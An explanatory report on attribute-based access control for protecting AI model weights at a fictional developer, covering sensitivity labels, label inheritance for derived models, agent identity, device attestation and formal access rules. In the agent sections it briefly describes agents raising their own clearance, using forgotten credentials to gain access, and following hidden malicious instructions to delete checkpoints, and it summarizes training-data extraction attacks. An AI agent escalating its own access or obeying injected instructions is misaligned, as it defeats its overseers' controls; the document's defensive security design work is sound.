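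CoSAI sorts signed claims into three types: integrity (the file has this hash), provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and general properties (the model has property P). A sensitivity label is a property claim. CoSAI lists data confidentiality as a subject these claims can cover, but doesn't define levels for it.

Bills of materials, which list the parts of a piece of software, come closer. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* has an optional field for constraints on sharing the data or components that a bill describes. Its values come from the Traffic Light Protocol, colour codes that security teams use to mark how widely recipients may share information. CycloneDX also has a free-text classification field for datasets. A competing format, SPDX 3.0, gives datasets an optional confidentiality level with four values from "clear" to "red", but its fields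 for models don't include one. These fields can record roughly how far an artifact may spread, but they don't record that its readers must belong to Heron.

A developer could put its own label in CycloneDX's general list of name-value properties, but it would need to check for duplicate names. The standard allows the same name to appear twice with different values, so a file could have both "level = 3" and "level = 1", and a program that reads only the last entry could apply the wrong one. The citations list is more useful. It records who supplied the information in each field, so it could hold what the "set by" column holds in the Heron checkpoint's label.

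These formats probably lack a full sensitivity label because they are mainly meant to let outsiders check models that developers have chosen to share. That purpose also affects how signing works. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a training workflow can sign a model with a short-lived certificate, and a public log of signatures helps expose an insider who signs something improperly. If the model is unreleased, competitors could learn from a public log when a run finished. OMS also works with a private Sigstore installation, which avoids this.

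### A rule for derived models

A registry entry or a signature covers one particular set of files. When Ana fine-tunes the checkpoint, the result has new contents and a new hash, so it needs its own label. CoSAI likewise says that developers must sign each derived model anew, whether they made it by retraining, fine-tuning, distillation or quantization. A simple rule can supply the first label. If an artifact has n inputs with levels L₁ to Lₙ and project sets P₁ to Pₙ, its own level and projects are

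L = max(L₁, …, Lₙ) and P = P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ,

where ∪ means "combined with". This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as every input's label. Handling flags follow the same principle, so a ban on commercial use carries over, and if nobody has checked one input for personal data, the result counts as unchecked too.

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the level 2 Heron checkpoint on level 3 Kite data. The level is max(2, 3) = 3 and the project set is {Heron} ∪ {Kite}, so the new model gets the label "level 3, Heron and Kite". Ana cannot read it, because she has clearance 2 and doesn't work on Kite. The model came from her own project's checkpoint, but it now contains whatever it learned from Kite's data.

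The fictional developer requires readers to belong to every project listed on a label, because the rule adds projects to labels and an added project must never widen access. A dataset that both teams may use gets a third project name, and both teams become members of that project.

| Derived artifact | Inputs | Inherited label |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Heron checkpoint (level 2) and Kite data (level 3) | Level 3, Heron and Kite |
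| Merged model | Heron checkpoint (level 2) and a Kite model (level 1) | Level 2, Heron and Kite |
| Distilled model | Small Heron model (level 1) and answers from a Kite model (level 3) | Level 3, Heron and Kite |
| Quantized copy | Heron checkpoint (level 2) | Level 2, Heron |

Merging combines the weights of two models, for instance by averaging them. Under the inheritance rule, the merged model gets the higher of their two levels. This may be too low, because two models that each fall just short of a dangerous ability might have it once combined. Similarly, fine-tuning a level 1 model on level 0 virology papers can make it more dangerous, but the rule would leave it at level 1. An inherited level should therefore be a minimum, which capability tests can raise.

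Distillation trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The training job may read only a file of answers and never open the teacher's weights, so the student inherits the teacher's label only if the answers have it. Giving the answers that label is often too strict, because a student that learned only to format dates from a level 3 teacher would also be at level 3. But if the developer labels all answers level 0 because customers can get similar ones online, an insider could use millions of them to train a level 0 imitation of the teacher.

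A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 140-gigabyte file to 35 gigabytes and usually leaves most of the model's abilities intact. The label inherited from the original is therefore about right, though the smaller file is easier to smuggle out. The greater danger is that nobody applies the inheritance rule, because people think of the quantized file as the same model even though its hash is different. A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force covers signatures for both full-precision and quantized weights.

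### Whether weights need the label of their training data

The rule treats a model as if it contained its training data. If training left only general skills in the weights and no trace of particular documents, the Kite data's level would be a poor guide to the weights' level.

Models memorize some of their training text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which attackers with no access to the weights recovered hundreds of exact training passages, some of them rare and sensitive. In another study, researchers extracted training text from commercial models despite their safety training. Researchers could also reconstruct certain copyrighted books almost completely from models with openly released weights. Memorization increased with model size and with how often a text appeared in the training data.

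Private data that a developer adds late in training is also at risk. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) used a simple attack on open-weight models. Developers introduce the formatting that marks chat turns only in the later stages of training, and someone who holds the weights can feed it in directly. Given this formatting, the models repeated many of their training prompts. The paper concludes that distillation probably passes some of the original training samples to the student model, which supports giving the student the teacher's label. It also argues that the patterns in such data can be as valuable as the exact words.

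However, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that a text's presence in the training data doesn't mean that anyone can extract it. The link between memorization and repetition also suggests that a record that appears once in the data is usually harder to extract than a famous book. For many datasets, then, the inheritance rule is stricter than the extraction risk requires.

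A developer can test whether its own model has memorized training text. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) splits each training text in half and prompts the model with the first half to see whether it produces the second. One of the paper's definitions of memorization compares models trained with and without the example, to allow for text that any model could guess. The 2026 study of near-verbatim extraction recommends running the same procedure on texts that were not in the training data, where any apparent success is a false alarm. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tries to recover users' private prompts from responses that the attacker already knows, and its setup covers adapters as well as full fine-tuning. An adapter trained on level 3 data should therefore start at level 3, however small it is.

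The inherited level is clearly justified if the tests recover Kite's data. Recovering nothing makes only a moderate case for a lower level, since a better attack may succeed next year and a thief with the weights can keep trying indefinitely. The tests are also of little use for assessing data that is sensitive because of what a model can learn from it. For example, a model fine-tuned on virus designs could learn to produce new ones without reproducing a sentence of the originals.

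Giving weights the label of their training data is therefore a sensible default, with exceptions for particular models. It adds few restrictions for models trained on text from public websites, which is at level 0 or 1 anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend something similar for research secrets, starting at their second security level. They say a developer should review any use of highly sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary.

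### Label creep and downgrading

The inheritance rule can raise an artifact's level or add a project to its label, but it can't lower the level or remove a project. Artifacts therefore drift towards the strictest label over time. Computer scientists call this label creep. Suppose each generation of a model has a 10% chance of including a level 3 input. After ten generations, about 65% of model lines (1 − 0.9¹⁰) will be at level 3. Project lists grow too. If the developer trains a spam filter on samples from 20 projects, only someone who belongs to all 20 may read the filter, and under a literal reading of the rule, every dataset it cleans inherits all 20 project names.

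The developer needs a controlled way to lower labels, or staff will lower them without approval. For a single model, the security team could ask for the list of inputs and the results of extraction tests and of capability tests run with refusals removed. If a second reviewer agrees, the team records the reason and signs a new label that applies to that file's hash. Sometimes it is simpler to retrain the model without the level 3 data, because then no one has to decide what the model memorized from it.

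Reviewing every file would overwhelm the team, so some outputs need a standing exemption. A single accuracy score from a level 3 run is derived from level 3 data but reveals very little of it. The team could approve a fixed report format with a few such numbers and let jobs publish reports in that format at level 1. The format has to be narrow, because an insider could hide data in a free-text field.

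Labels also need recalculating when an input's label changes. If the Kite data turns out to contain personal records, every model trained on it needs the personal-data flag, including models that other teams have since merged or distilled. The registry can find them only if it stores each artifact's inputs along with its label. Provenance formats can record this information even without a sensitivity field. CycloneDX can describe how a model was trained. C2PA, a group that sets standards for tracing digital content, publishes *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which lets the signed record of a dataset list the file it came from as an "ingredient".

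### Files without a label

Some files will have no label because a job crashed, someone copied a file from an old server, or a program changed a byte and therefore the file's hash. Until someone assigns a label, the access system should refuse requests for an unlabelled file from everyone except the security team and the job that created it. If the system treated unlabelled files as public, an insider could open any file by first removing its label. Treating a missing label as an empty project list would be no safer, since an empty list lets everyone pass.

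It is better to prevent unlabeled files from appearing. Hu and colleagues give the example of classified networks, where usually nobody can add an object without proper markings. An AI developer can have its storage service reject any new file without a label, and have each training job calculate its own label from its inputs before starting. Temporary files and crash dumps, which may contain parts of the weights, then get the job's label automatically.

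Files that predate the system are harder to label. Hu and colleagues mention scanning tools that assign attributes automatically, but a scanner that can find the word "confidential" in a memo can't find a project name in model weights. The developer could instead label old files in bulk, by training run or by folder, giving each group the highest level that any file in it might need. Refusing access to all unlabeled files on the first day would halt research, so the developer might apply that rule immediately to new files and give each project a few months to label its old ones. Meanwhile, the old files would keep their previous access lists. Projects should label the riskiest files first, such as recent checkpoints from the largest runs.

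## Attributes of people, services, AI agents and devices

Besides a reliable label on the Heron checkpoint, the access system needs reliable facts about whoever requests it. Five facts matter most for a human researcher such as Ana.

| Attribute | Who sets it | What ends it | How it commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Security team | A failed review, or a move to less sensitive work | It stays high after the need has gone |
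| Project membership | Project lead | A transfer, or the end of the project | Nobody removes people who have left |
| Employment status | Human resources | Resignation, dismissal or the end of a contract | The record changes days after the person leaves |
| Training | The team that runs the course | An expiry date | People vouch for themselves |
| Nationality or legal status | Human resources, with lawyers | New documents or a new law | The record has the wrong legal category |

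A private company usually decides for itself what clearance to give someone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend background screening for sensitive roles at their third security level. At the fifth, they would limit some secrets to people within one country's clearance system, which may require the government's help. Clearances tend to be too high, because researchers will complain if their clearance is too low but may never notice if it is too high. Giving each clearance an expiry date corrects this without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

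Project membership changes more often. The developer still has to keep lists of names, but only one per project instead of one per file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want documented approval for each change to such a list, and regular checks that the list matches the permissions people have. If an engineer from Kite joins Heron for two weeks to fix a bug, the project lead can set the membership to expire on the fifteenth day.

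Employment status should override the other attributes, so that one change by human resources ends all access. Contractors are a common gap because their records are often in a different database. The notice period is another gap, because the person still works for the company but has more reason to take files. Adding "leaving" as a third value, besides employed and not employed, would let the policy allow ordinary work but refuse bulk downloads.

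*Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019) suggests ranking attributes by confidence: low for self-reported values, medium for values from an authenticated source, and high for values from the original source. Confidence is low if Ana ticks a box to confirm that she took the privacy course, and high if the access system reads the course records directly. A policy could accept the ticked box for level 1 data but require the course record for level 3. Like a signed label, a value from the original source can still be wrong.

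The developer needs a person's nationality only where an artifact's export flag requires it. In their 2014 guide, Hu and colleagues list nationality and "US Person status" as separate attributes, which matters because US export rules generally treat permanent residents as US persons. If Ana is a French citizen with a US green card, a system that stores only "nationality = France" may wrongly refuse her. Hu and colleagues also warn that patterns of granted and refused requests can reveal people's attributes, so access logs need protection. The developer can reduce the privacy risk by giving the access system only the lawyers' conclusion (for example, "may receive files under this rule") and keeping passport details elsewhere.

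### Why nobody may edit their own clearance

The 2014 guide doesn't allow people to change their own clearances. If Ana could raise hers from 2 to 3, clearances would restrict only people honest enough not to raise their own.

A ban on direct edits still leaves indirect ways to raise a clearance. Two members of the security team could raise each other's clearances. An engineer who runs the staff database could bypass the approval form, and an AI agent with permission to correct errors there could raise its own account's clearance. For stricter security, the 2019 guide by Hu and colleagues suggests logging every attribute change along with its approval. The developer could then compare clearances with approvals every night and suspend any increase that lacks an approval.

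These precautions have to cover several teams because ABAC has more roots of trust (parties whose word the system accepts without further proof) than an access control list, which relies mainly on the file's owner. In a 2019 correction, Hu and colleagues added environment conditions as an input to their diagram of the ABAC trust chain. Ana's request for the checkpoint depends on at least five parties: the security team, Heron's project lead, human resources, the team that manages laptops, and the author of the policy.

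If each party's information is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right for about 95% of requests (0.99⁵). Most of the errors will lock out someone who should have access, because the rule requires every condition to hold. A stranger with no clearance, project or job could get in only if several errors happened at once, but a researcher who left Heron last week could get in through a single error, since their clearance, job and laptop are still valid.

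The extra roots also limit what one corrupt insider can do. The owner of an access control list can add anyone to it. A project lead can add a friend to Heron, but the friend still needs a clearance from the security team. The policy's author remains a single point of failure, because one bad rule can grant access regardless of attributes.

### Training jobs and build services

Programs make many of the requests for weights. A training job needs attributes much like Ana's: a project, a maximum level, and the operations it may perform. It also needs a record of who started it and which version of the code it runs. These values are self-reported if the submitter fills them in. The job scheduler can instead copy them from the approved plan for the run and refuse any that exceed the submitter's own.

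The job must then prove which job it is. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) name one candidate method: SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE, software that implements it. SPIRE works roughly as follows:

1. A small program on each server proves to a central service which server it is on.
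2. When a job asks for an identity, that program asks the operating system which software the job is running and under which account.
3. It compares the answer with the entries that administrators have registered.
4. If they match, it gives the job a short-lived cryptographic identity.

No engineer has to put a password in a configuration file, where a thief might find it.

A build service, which turns source code into the software that training jobs run, does not need to read weights. Even with read clearance 0, it could be dangerous, because anyone who controls it can insert code into a job that has clearance 3. The developer should therefore restrict who can change the build service as tightly as who can read the most sensitive artifact that the resulting software will handle.

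Shared service accounts can hide who made a request. Hu and colleagues warn that if the system bases a decision only on a program's own credential, it can't attribute the request to the person using the program. Suppose ten researchers start jobs through one account called "heron-train". If the log records only that the account copied the checkpoint at 3:12 a.m., any of the ten could have made the copy. Each request needs to identify both the account and the person using it.

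### AI agents that act for someone

An AI agent is harder to govern than a training job because nobody knows in advance which files it will request. Booth and colleagues raise the open question of how an organisation can give an agent only the permissions it needs when its actions aren't fully predictable.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to compare last week's Heron checkpoints. The agent has clearance 3 and access to both the Heron and Kite projects because many employees use it. If only the agent's attributes count, Ana can get level 3 information about Kite by asking the agent for it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. If only Ana's attributes count, the agent can do anything she can, so a malicious instruction hidden in a document could make it delete the checkpoints she asked it to compare.

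A safer rule is to allow only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. For clearances C and project sets P,

C = min(C_user, C_agent, C_task) and P = P_user ∩ P_agent ∩ P_task,

where ∩ means "the members that all the sets share". If the task allows level 2 and Heron, the agent gets min(2, 3, 2) = 2 and {Heron}. Operations combine in the same way, so a task limited to reading rules out deletion. If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, the second agent's attributes join the calculation and can only tighten the limits. This is the reverse of label inheritance, which takes the maximum and the union.

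The rule's effectiveness depends on its task limits. Either Ana or a fixed template should set them, because an agent that writes its own limits is authorizing itself. The rule is also too strict for some useful work, such as a scanner that searches level 3 datasets for leaked passwords and tells Ana only how many it found. The security team could give the scanner a standing exemption with a narrow output format.

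An agent's memory is a harder problem. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of information that an agent has gathered from several sources, and whether a user may see the combined answer. An agent that read Kite's files for a colleague in the morning could repeat their contents to Ana in the afternoon without opening another file. The developer can either give the agent a separate memory for each user or label the memory according to everything that went into it.

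NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people commonly share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own accounts. An investigator may then be unable to tell whether a person or their agent copied a file. The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. The log can then record, for example, "agent 41, for Ana, task 7".

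Long-lived access keys are another weakness because anyone who finds one can use it. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. A key that expires after ten minutes is much less useful to a thief or a misbehaving agent. Some newer tokens (digital passes that a program presents with each request) require the holder to prove possession of a separate private key, so a stolen token doesn't work on its own.

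Asking a person to approve each sensitive request works badly at high volume, because people who see dozens of requests a day start clicking "allow" without reading them. Approval prompts make more sense for rare actions, such as copying weights out of the research cluster.

### Standards for agent identity

As of mid-November 2026, NIST had no finished guide to agent identity. It published its concept paper in February and took comments until April 2. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has a summary of the responses on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for superintelligence), and still invites comments there. The project covers agents inside organisations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources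 for later. This scope suits a developer protecting its own weights.

The paper proposes building on existing standards. OAuth lets a user grant a program limited access through a token, without sharing a password. SCIM creates, updates and removes identities across many systems, which would help a developer delete an agent everywhere at once. Next Generation Access Control, itself an ABAC standard, represents users, objects and attributes as a connected graph. Booth and colleagues consider it suitable for agents because it supports delegation and policies that change in response to events.

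The Rich Authorization Requests specification lets a program request specific access, such as "read this checkpoint", instead of a broad category of access. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to pass the details of a request along a chain of people and agents so that permissions shrink at each step, as in the rule above.

The guidance on tokens is further along. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from attackers. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The second post in NIST's series on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on October 27. Developers have little reason to wait for the finished guide, because they can already give each agent its own identity and a short-lived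 token with narrow permissions.

### Devices

Ana may have the right clearance and still request the checkpoint from a laptop that an attacker controls. Device posture, the measured security state of the machine, lets the policy take this into account. It usually includes:

- **Management enrolment.** The company's management software controls the machine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this from their second security level, so that the company can enforce settings and wipe a lost device remotely. At the third level they ban personal devices for sensitive research, even over a remote desktop.
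- **Disk encryption.** This protects a checkpoint on a stolen laptop that is switched off. It doesn't stop malware that runs while Ana is logged in.
- **Patch state.** An unpatched machine has flaws that attackers already know about. A rule that demands the newest patch would lock out most of the company on the day of each release, so the policy might allow a week, or a day for a flaw that attackers are already using.
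- **Endpoint monitoring.** Security software watches for suspicious behaviour. The useful attribute is when it last sent a report, since an attacker may have switched it off after installation.
- **Hardware-backed identity.** A security chip holds a private key that software can use but can't copy. A thief with Ana's password and a copy of her disk still can't make another computer pass as hers.

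The laptop reports much of this information, so malware with full control of the laptop can send false reports. The chip proves which machine is making the request, but that machine may still be infected.

Attestation goes further by giving evidence of the software that a machine started with. It suits servers especially well:

1. As the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it.
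2. The security chip adds each hash h to a running value v, using v_new = H(v_old ‖ h), where H is a hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Software can extend the value but can't set it to one of its own choosing.
3. The access system sends the server a random number. The chip signs that number together with the final value, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer.
4. The access system compares the value with the one it expects from approved software, and releases the weights only if they match.

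Changing one byte of the measured software changes the final value. A developer with thousands of identical servers can keep a short list of acceptable values, but laptops vary more. Attestation can miss an attacker who breaks in through a flaw after startup, because the value reflects the software at startup and may not change. Approved software with an undiscovered flaw also passes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend physical checks as well, including taking some devices apart to look for unauthorised hardware.

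The guides classify devices differently. Hu and colleagues list the device that sends a request among the subject's attributes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer to user, resource and context attributes, and appear to count device posture as context. The choice matters in practice because if the developer stores "healthy laptop" in Ana's record, the value still applies when she logs in from a hotel computer. A separate record for each machine avoids this, because the system can look up both Ana and her current machine at each request.

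### Network, location and time

The 2014 guide lists location as both a subject attribute and an environment condition, so the categories overlap. Who measures the value matters more than which category it belongs to. The guide requires environment conditions to be tamper-proof, so an access decision cannot rely on a laptop's own clock or reported location.

The network is fairly easy to verify, because the storage service can detect whether a connection comes from the research cluster or the internet. Location is weaker evidence, because companies usually infer it from an internet address, and a thief can route traffic through another country or a colleague's infected computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fourth level allows remote access only from approved, fixed office locations, and their fifth bans remote work on the most sensitive material. For an AI agent in a data centre, the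 policy may need both the agent's location and that of the person it works for.

Restricting access to office hours inconveniences researchers with deadlines and does little to stop an insider, who can steal during those hours. Time is more useful for setting end dates on clearances and memberships. A company-wide threat level can also help, because the security team could raise it during a suspected break-in to make the policy refuse all bulk copies, without editing anyone's record.

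### How long an outdated attribute keeps working

To save time, an access system often keeps a temporary copy, or cache, of attributes it has looked up. Suppose it caches attributes for 15 minutes, and downloading the Heron weights takes 8 minutes. At 10:00, human resources records that a researcher has left the company.

If the system refreshed its copy just before 10:00, it will treat the researcher as an employee until almost 10:15. A download that starts then will finish at about 10:23. The table shows the worst case for several designs.

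| Design | Last download can start | Last data leaves | Can a full copy begun after 10:00 finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute cache, check at the start only | 10:15 | 10:23 | Yes |
| 1-minute cache, check at the start only | 10:01 | 10:09 | Yes |
| 15-minute cache, check every minute | 10:15 | 10:16 | Yes |
| 1-minute cache, check every minute | 10:01 | 10:02 | No |
| Change signal within 5 seconds, check every minute | 10:00:05 | About 10:01 | No |

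Shortening the cache works well only in combination with repeated checks during a download. A shorter cache alone can't stop a download that has already started, and repeated checks against a 15-minute cache keep returning the same outdated answer. With change signals, the access system doesn't have to wait for its copy of an attribute to expire, because the attribute's source sends a message as soon as the value changes. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines such messages, including one for a device that no longer meets company rules. If the storage service also cuts off open downloads when a signal arrives, data stops leaving within seconds. Signals can get lost, so a short cache is still a sensible backup.

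The 2019 guide by Hu and colleagues advises against updating attributes while an authorization is in progress, because mixing old and new values could lead to a faulty decision. This is reasonable when the decision takes milliseconds, but if a developer treats an entire download as one authorization, revoking a thief's access would have no effect until the download finished.

Short caches add lookups and, more seriously, make an outage harder to ride out. With 3,000 active users and programs, shortening the cache from 15 minutes to 1 raises lookups from about 200 a minute to 3,000, which an ordinary server can handle. But if the attribute source fails for ten minutes, a system with a 15-minute cache can keep serving many users, while one with a 1-minute cache soon has to refuse nearly everyone or accept expired values. Hu and colleagues describe a ship at sea that stores its crew's attributes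 locally for a whole voyage, because the crew barely changes and the connection is poor. An AI developer's staff changes more often, its networks are better, and a stolen file can't be recovered. The developer might therefore accept expired values for level 1 files and refuse them for level 3.

All these figures are measured from 10:00, when someone updated the record. If the researcher left on Monday and human resources heard on Thursday, the delay was three days, and a faster cache would have saved only minutes. Connecting the access system directly to the resignation and dismissal process may help more than any change to the cache.

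A three-week training job is harder to handle than a download because it loads the weights into memory at the start and keeps them even if its later requests are refused. Only stopping the job takes the weights away. If the job saves a checkpoint every two hours and uses 4,000 processors at $2 an hour each, stopping it abruptly can waste up to $16,000 of computing. That is a small loss compared with the value of the weights if someone is using the job to steal them, but an unnecessary one if the signal that prompted the stop was a mistake.

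Frequent checks make a mistaken interruption more likely. A job that renews its credentials every hour does so 504 times in three weeks. If each renewal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly refused, the chance of at least one interruption is about 5%. The system can retry for a few minutes after a technical failure and stop the job immediately only when an authority has revoked something the job relies on.

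The fictional developer also needs a plan for when the person who started the job leaves. If the job's permissions depend entirely on Ana's, her resignation in the second week ends Heron's main training run. If they don't depend on her at all, code she wrote keeps its access to the weights after she leaves. The developer therefore gives each long job an identity that belongs to the project and makes a named employee responsible for it. When Ana leaves, a colleague has one day to review the code and take over the job. If nobody does, the job saves a final checkpoint and stops.

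## How the attributes combine into one decision

Once the access system has the Heron checkpoint's label and current facts about Ana and her laptop, it needs a rule that turns them into a single answer. Mathematically, the rule is a function with four inputs:

decide(s, o, op, e) = permit or deny.

Here s is the subject, o is the object, op is the operation, and e is the circumstances of the request, including the network and the state of the machine. The same inputs always produce the same decision, so if the log records the attribute values behind each request, an auditor can recompute any past decision and check that it was correct.

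*A Unified Attribute-Based Access Control Model Covering DAC, MAC and RBAC* (Jin, Krishnan and Sandhu, 2012) presented ABACα, one of the earliest formal models of such functions. ABACα has just enough features to reproduce access control lists, clearances and roles. It has a separate true-or-false function for each operation. Each function can compare ordered values such as levels, test whether one set contains another, and join the tests with "and", "or" and "not". ABACα leaves out environment conditions, so an AI developer has to add conditions on the device and the network.

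### The rule for reading weights

The fictional developer permits a subject to read raw weights only if the request satisfies four clauses:

1. **Level.** The subject's clearance is at least as high as the object's level.
2. **Projects.** Every project on the label is among the subject's projects.
3. **Device.** The machine complies with company rules, and its last check was no more than 15 minutes ago.
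4. **Network.** If the object is at level 3, the request comes from the secure research network.

In symbols, with C for clearance, L for level and P for a set of projects, decide(s, o, read, e) = permit exactly when

C(s) ≥ L(o) ∧ P(o) ⊆ P(s) ∧ compliant(e) ∧ age(e) ≤ 15 ∧ (L(o) < 3 ∨ secure(e)).

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ⊆ means "is contained in", and age(e) is the number of minutes since the device check. The last bracket expresses clause 4 with "or" instead of "if", so it is true when the level is below 3 or the network is secure.

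| Request | Level | Projects | Device | Network | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana reads the Heron checkpoint on a compliant laptop, checked 4 minutes ago | Pass (2 ≥ 2) | Pass | Pass | Not needed | Permit |
| Ana repeats the request when the last check is 50 minutes old | Pass | Pass | Fail | Not needed | Deny |
| Ana requests the derived "level 3, Heron and Kite" model from the ordinary office network | Fail (2 < 3) | Fail (no Kite) | Pass | Fail | Deny |
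| A Kite researcher with clearance 3 requests the Heron checkpoint | Pass (3 ≥ 2) | Fail (no Heron) | Pass | Not needed | Deny |
| A Heron training job with a level 2 limit reads the checkpoint from a server checked 2 minutes ago | Pass (2 ≥ 2) | Pass | Pass | Not needed | Permit |
| An engineer with clearance 3 and both projects requests the level 3 model from home | Pass (3 ≥ 3) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Deny |

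In the second row, Ana's laptop only has to complete a new check before she tries again. For her third request, she would need clearance 3 from the security team, Kite membership from its project lead, and a machine on the secure network. If the refusal message lists only the first failed clause, she will discover the others one at a time. Hu and colleagues suggest that in some circumstances people should be able to find out why the system refused them and correct any mistake. They also note that hiding which rules apply to which objects makes it harder for an unauthorized person to know which attributes to manipulate. The developer could explain device failures, which Ana can fix herself, and send her to the security team about the rest.

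The Kite researcher has more clearance than the checkpoint requires, but still can't access it without the required project. The same rule applies to the training job as to Ana, except that attestation of the job's server replaces the laptop check. The rule would also apply to an AI agent, which would have only the clearance and projects that its user, its task and its own account all allow.

Because "and" joins the four clauses, adding a fifth, such as a test of employment or export status, can only turn permits into denials. Adding an "or" is riskier. If an engineer appends "or the requester is on the emergency team" to the whole rule, anyone on that team can read every file from any machine, regardless of clearance. A reviewer with little time should therefore look for each "or" first. The one in the network clause is safe because the other three clauses still apply. A working system must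 also handle missing attributes and conflicting rules, and standards such as XACML specify how.

### Why each operation needs its own rule

Reading the checkpoint gives Ana the weights themselves. Most of her colleagues want only the model's answers, and some programs need to delete or move the file without using it.

| Operation | What the requester gains | The fictional developer's rule |
|---|---|---|
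| Query | Answers, while the weights stay on the server | Clearance 1 and a daily limit if the model has had refusal training; otherwise the four-clause rule |
| Load for inference | A running model, but no file to take away | Registered serving jobs on attested servers only |
| Read raw weights | The complete file | The four-clause rule |
| Copy | A second file in another place | The four-clause rule, and a destination at least as restricted as the source |
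| Delete | Nothing, but everyone else loses the file | Project maintainers, with a second approval for the last copy |
| Relabel | Control over later decisions about the file | Any project member may raise the level; only the security team, with a second approval, may lower it |

If a single "use" permission covered both querying and reading, each of the 500 employees who chat with Heron could also download it. Separate rules might limit downloading to 20 people. Loading also carries risk, because the serving program holds the whole model in memory. As with the build service, the developer has to restrict changes to that program's code as tightly as read access to the weights.

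The copying rule has to include every clause of the reading rule. Otherwise Ana could take a file she isn't allowed to read, copy it into her own folder and read it there. Without the condition on the destination, she could copy the checkpoint into a level 1 folder whose files take the folder's label, and Heron researchers with clearance 1 could then open it.

Jin and colleagues show how military-style control prevents such leaks. A program may write to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the program's clearance, so it can't copy anything it has read into a lower-level object. In the "liberal" version, a program with clearance 1 can overwrite a level 3 file that it can't read. That keeps the contents secret, but a junior employee's program could destroy the company's best checkpoint. The "strict" version lets a program write only to objects at its own level. To write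 a level 1 note, Ana would have to start a session with clearance 1, in which she couldn't open the level 2 checkpoint.

Clearance is a poor test for whether to allow a deletion, because deleting a file reveals nothing about its contents. A clean-up job may need to delete thousands of old level 3 checkpoints without reading any of them, and a researcher who reads a checkpoint every day may never need to delete it.

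Reviewers also have to consider operations in combination, because someone who can lower an object's label may then be able to read the object. Jin and colleagues avoid this in their military-style configuration by refusing every request to relabel an object. An AI developer can't refuse every request, because a new capability test may require a higher level.

### From written policy to software

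Hu and colleagues call the written version of a policy "natural language policy" and the version that software can carry out "digital policy". Suppose the natural language policy is "Staff may download restricted models only if they need them for their work and use a secure machine."

An engineer who translates this sentence has to make several decisions that its author may never have considered. One is whether "staff" includes contractors and training jobs. "Download" clearly covers reading and copying, but perhaps not loading. Project membership is the obvious test of need, though it also admits a Heron office manager who never touches the weights. The engineer also has to choose the time limit when turning "secure machine" into "compliant and checked within 15 minutes".

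Because of this kind of ambiguity, Hu and colleagues want only authorized people who can interpret the written policy to write the digital rules. One written sentence may need several rules, so they also recommend keeping a record that links each rule to the sentence behind it. If the developer later decides that "secure machine" means one in a company office, it can use the record to find the rules to change. The rules need as much protection as the files, because a one-character change from C(s) ≥ L(o) to C(s) ≤ L(o) would let a Heron employee with clearance 0 pass the level test for the most sensitive Heron models.

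Organisations that have relied on access lists often have no written policy to translate into rules, because file owners used informal criteria, such as whether they knew the person or the person's employer. Software can't apply that test, so the developer first has to get owners to write down what they were really checking.

A policy about policies, or "metapolicy", settles who may write rules and which rule wins a conflict. Hu and colleagues advise that a subordinate organisation should not normally make its local rules less strict than the central ones. The fictional developer can apply this to projects by joining the two with "and":

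decision = company rule ∧ project rule.

Heron's lead can then forbid copying during the last week of a training run but can't waive the device check, because the project rule can't admit anyone the company rule refuses.

### A formula or a list

The reading rule is a formula. A developer could instead list every permitted combination of subject and object. Biswas, Sandhu and Krishnan (2016), in *Label-Based Access Control*, define a very simple model of this second kind, called LaBAC. It uses one attribute for users and one for objects, and both kinds of attribute consist of labels. The policy for each operation is a list of pairs. A subject s may perform operation op on an object o exactly when

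there is a u in labels(s) and a v in labels(o) such that (u, v) ∈ Policy_op.

The list for reading might contain the pair ("clearance 2, Heron", "level 2, Heron"), which lets Ana open the checkpoint. Since one matching pair is enough, each label has to describe a whole combination. If the derived model had "Heron" and "Kite" as two separate labels, anyone on Heron would get access through the first, although the developer requires membership of both.

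Lists of this kind can become very long. Four levels and two projects give 16 possible labels for subjects and 16 for objects, or 256 pairs. The level clause allows 10 of the 16 combinations of clearance and level. For each project, the project clause rules out only one of the four cases, where the object requires the project and the subject lacks it, so it allows 3² = 9 of the 16 combinations of project sets. A list that matches the first two clauses therefore has 10 × 9 = 90 pairs. With 20 projects it has 10 × 3²⁰, or about 35 billion, while the formula stays the same.

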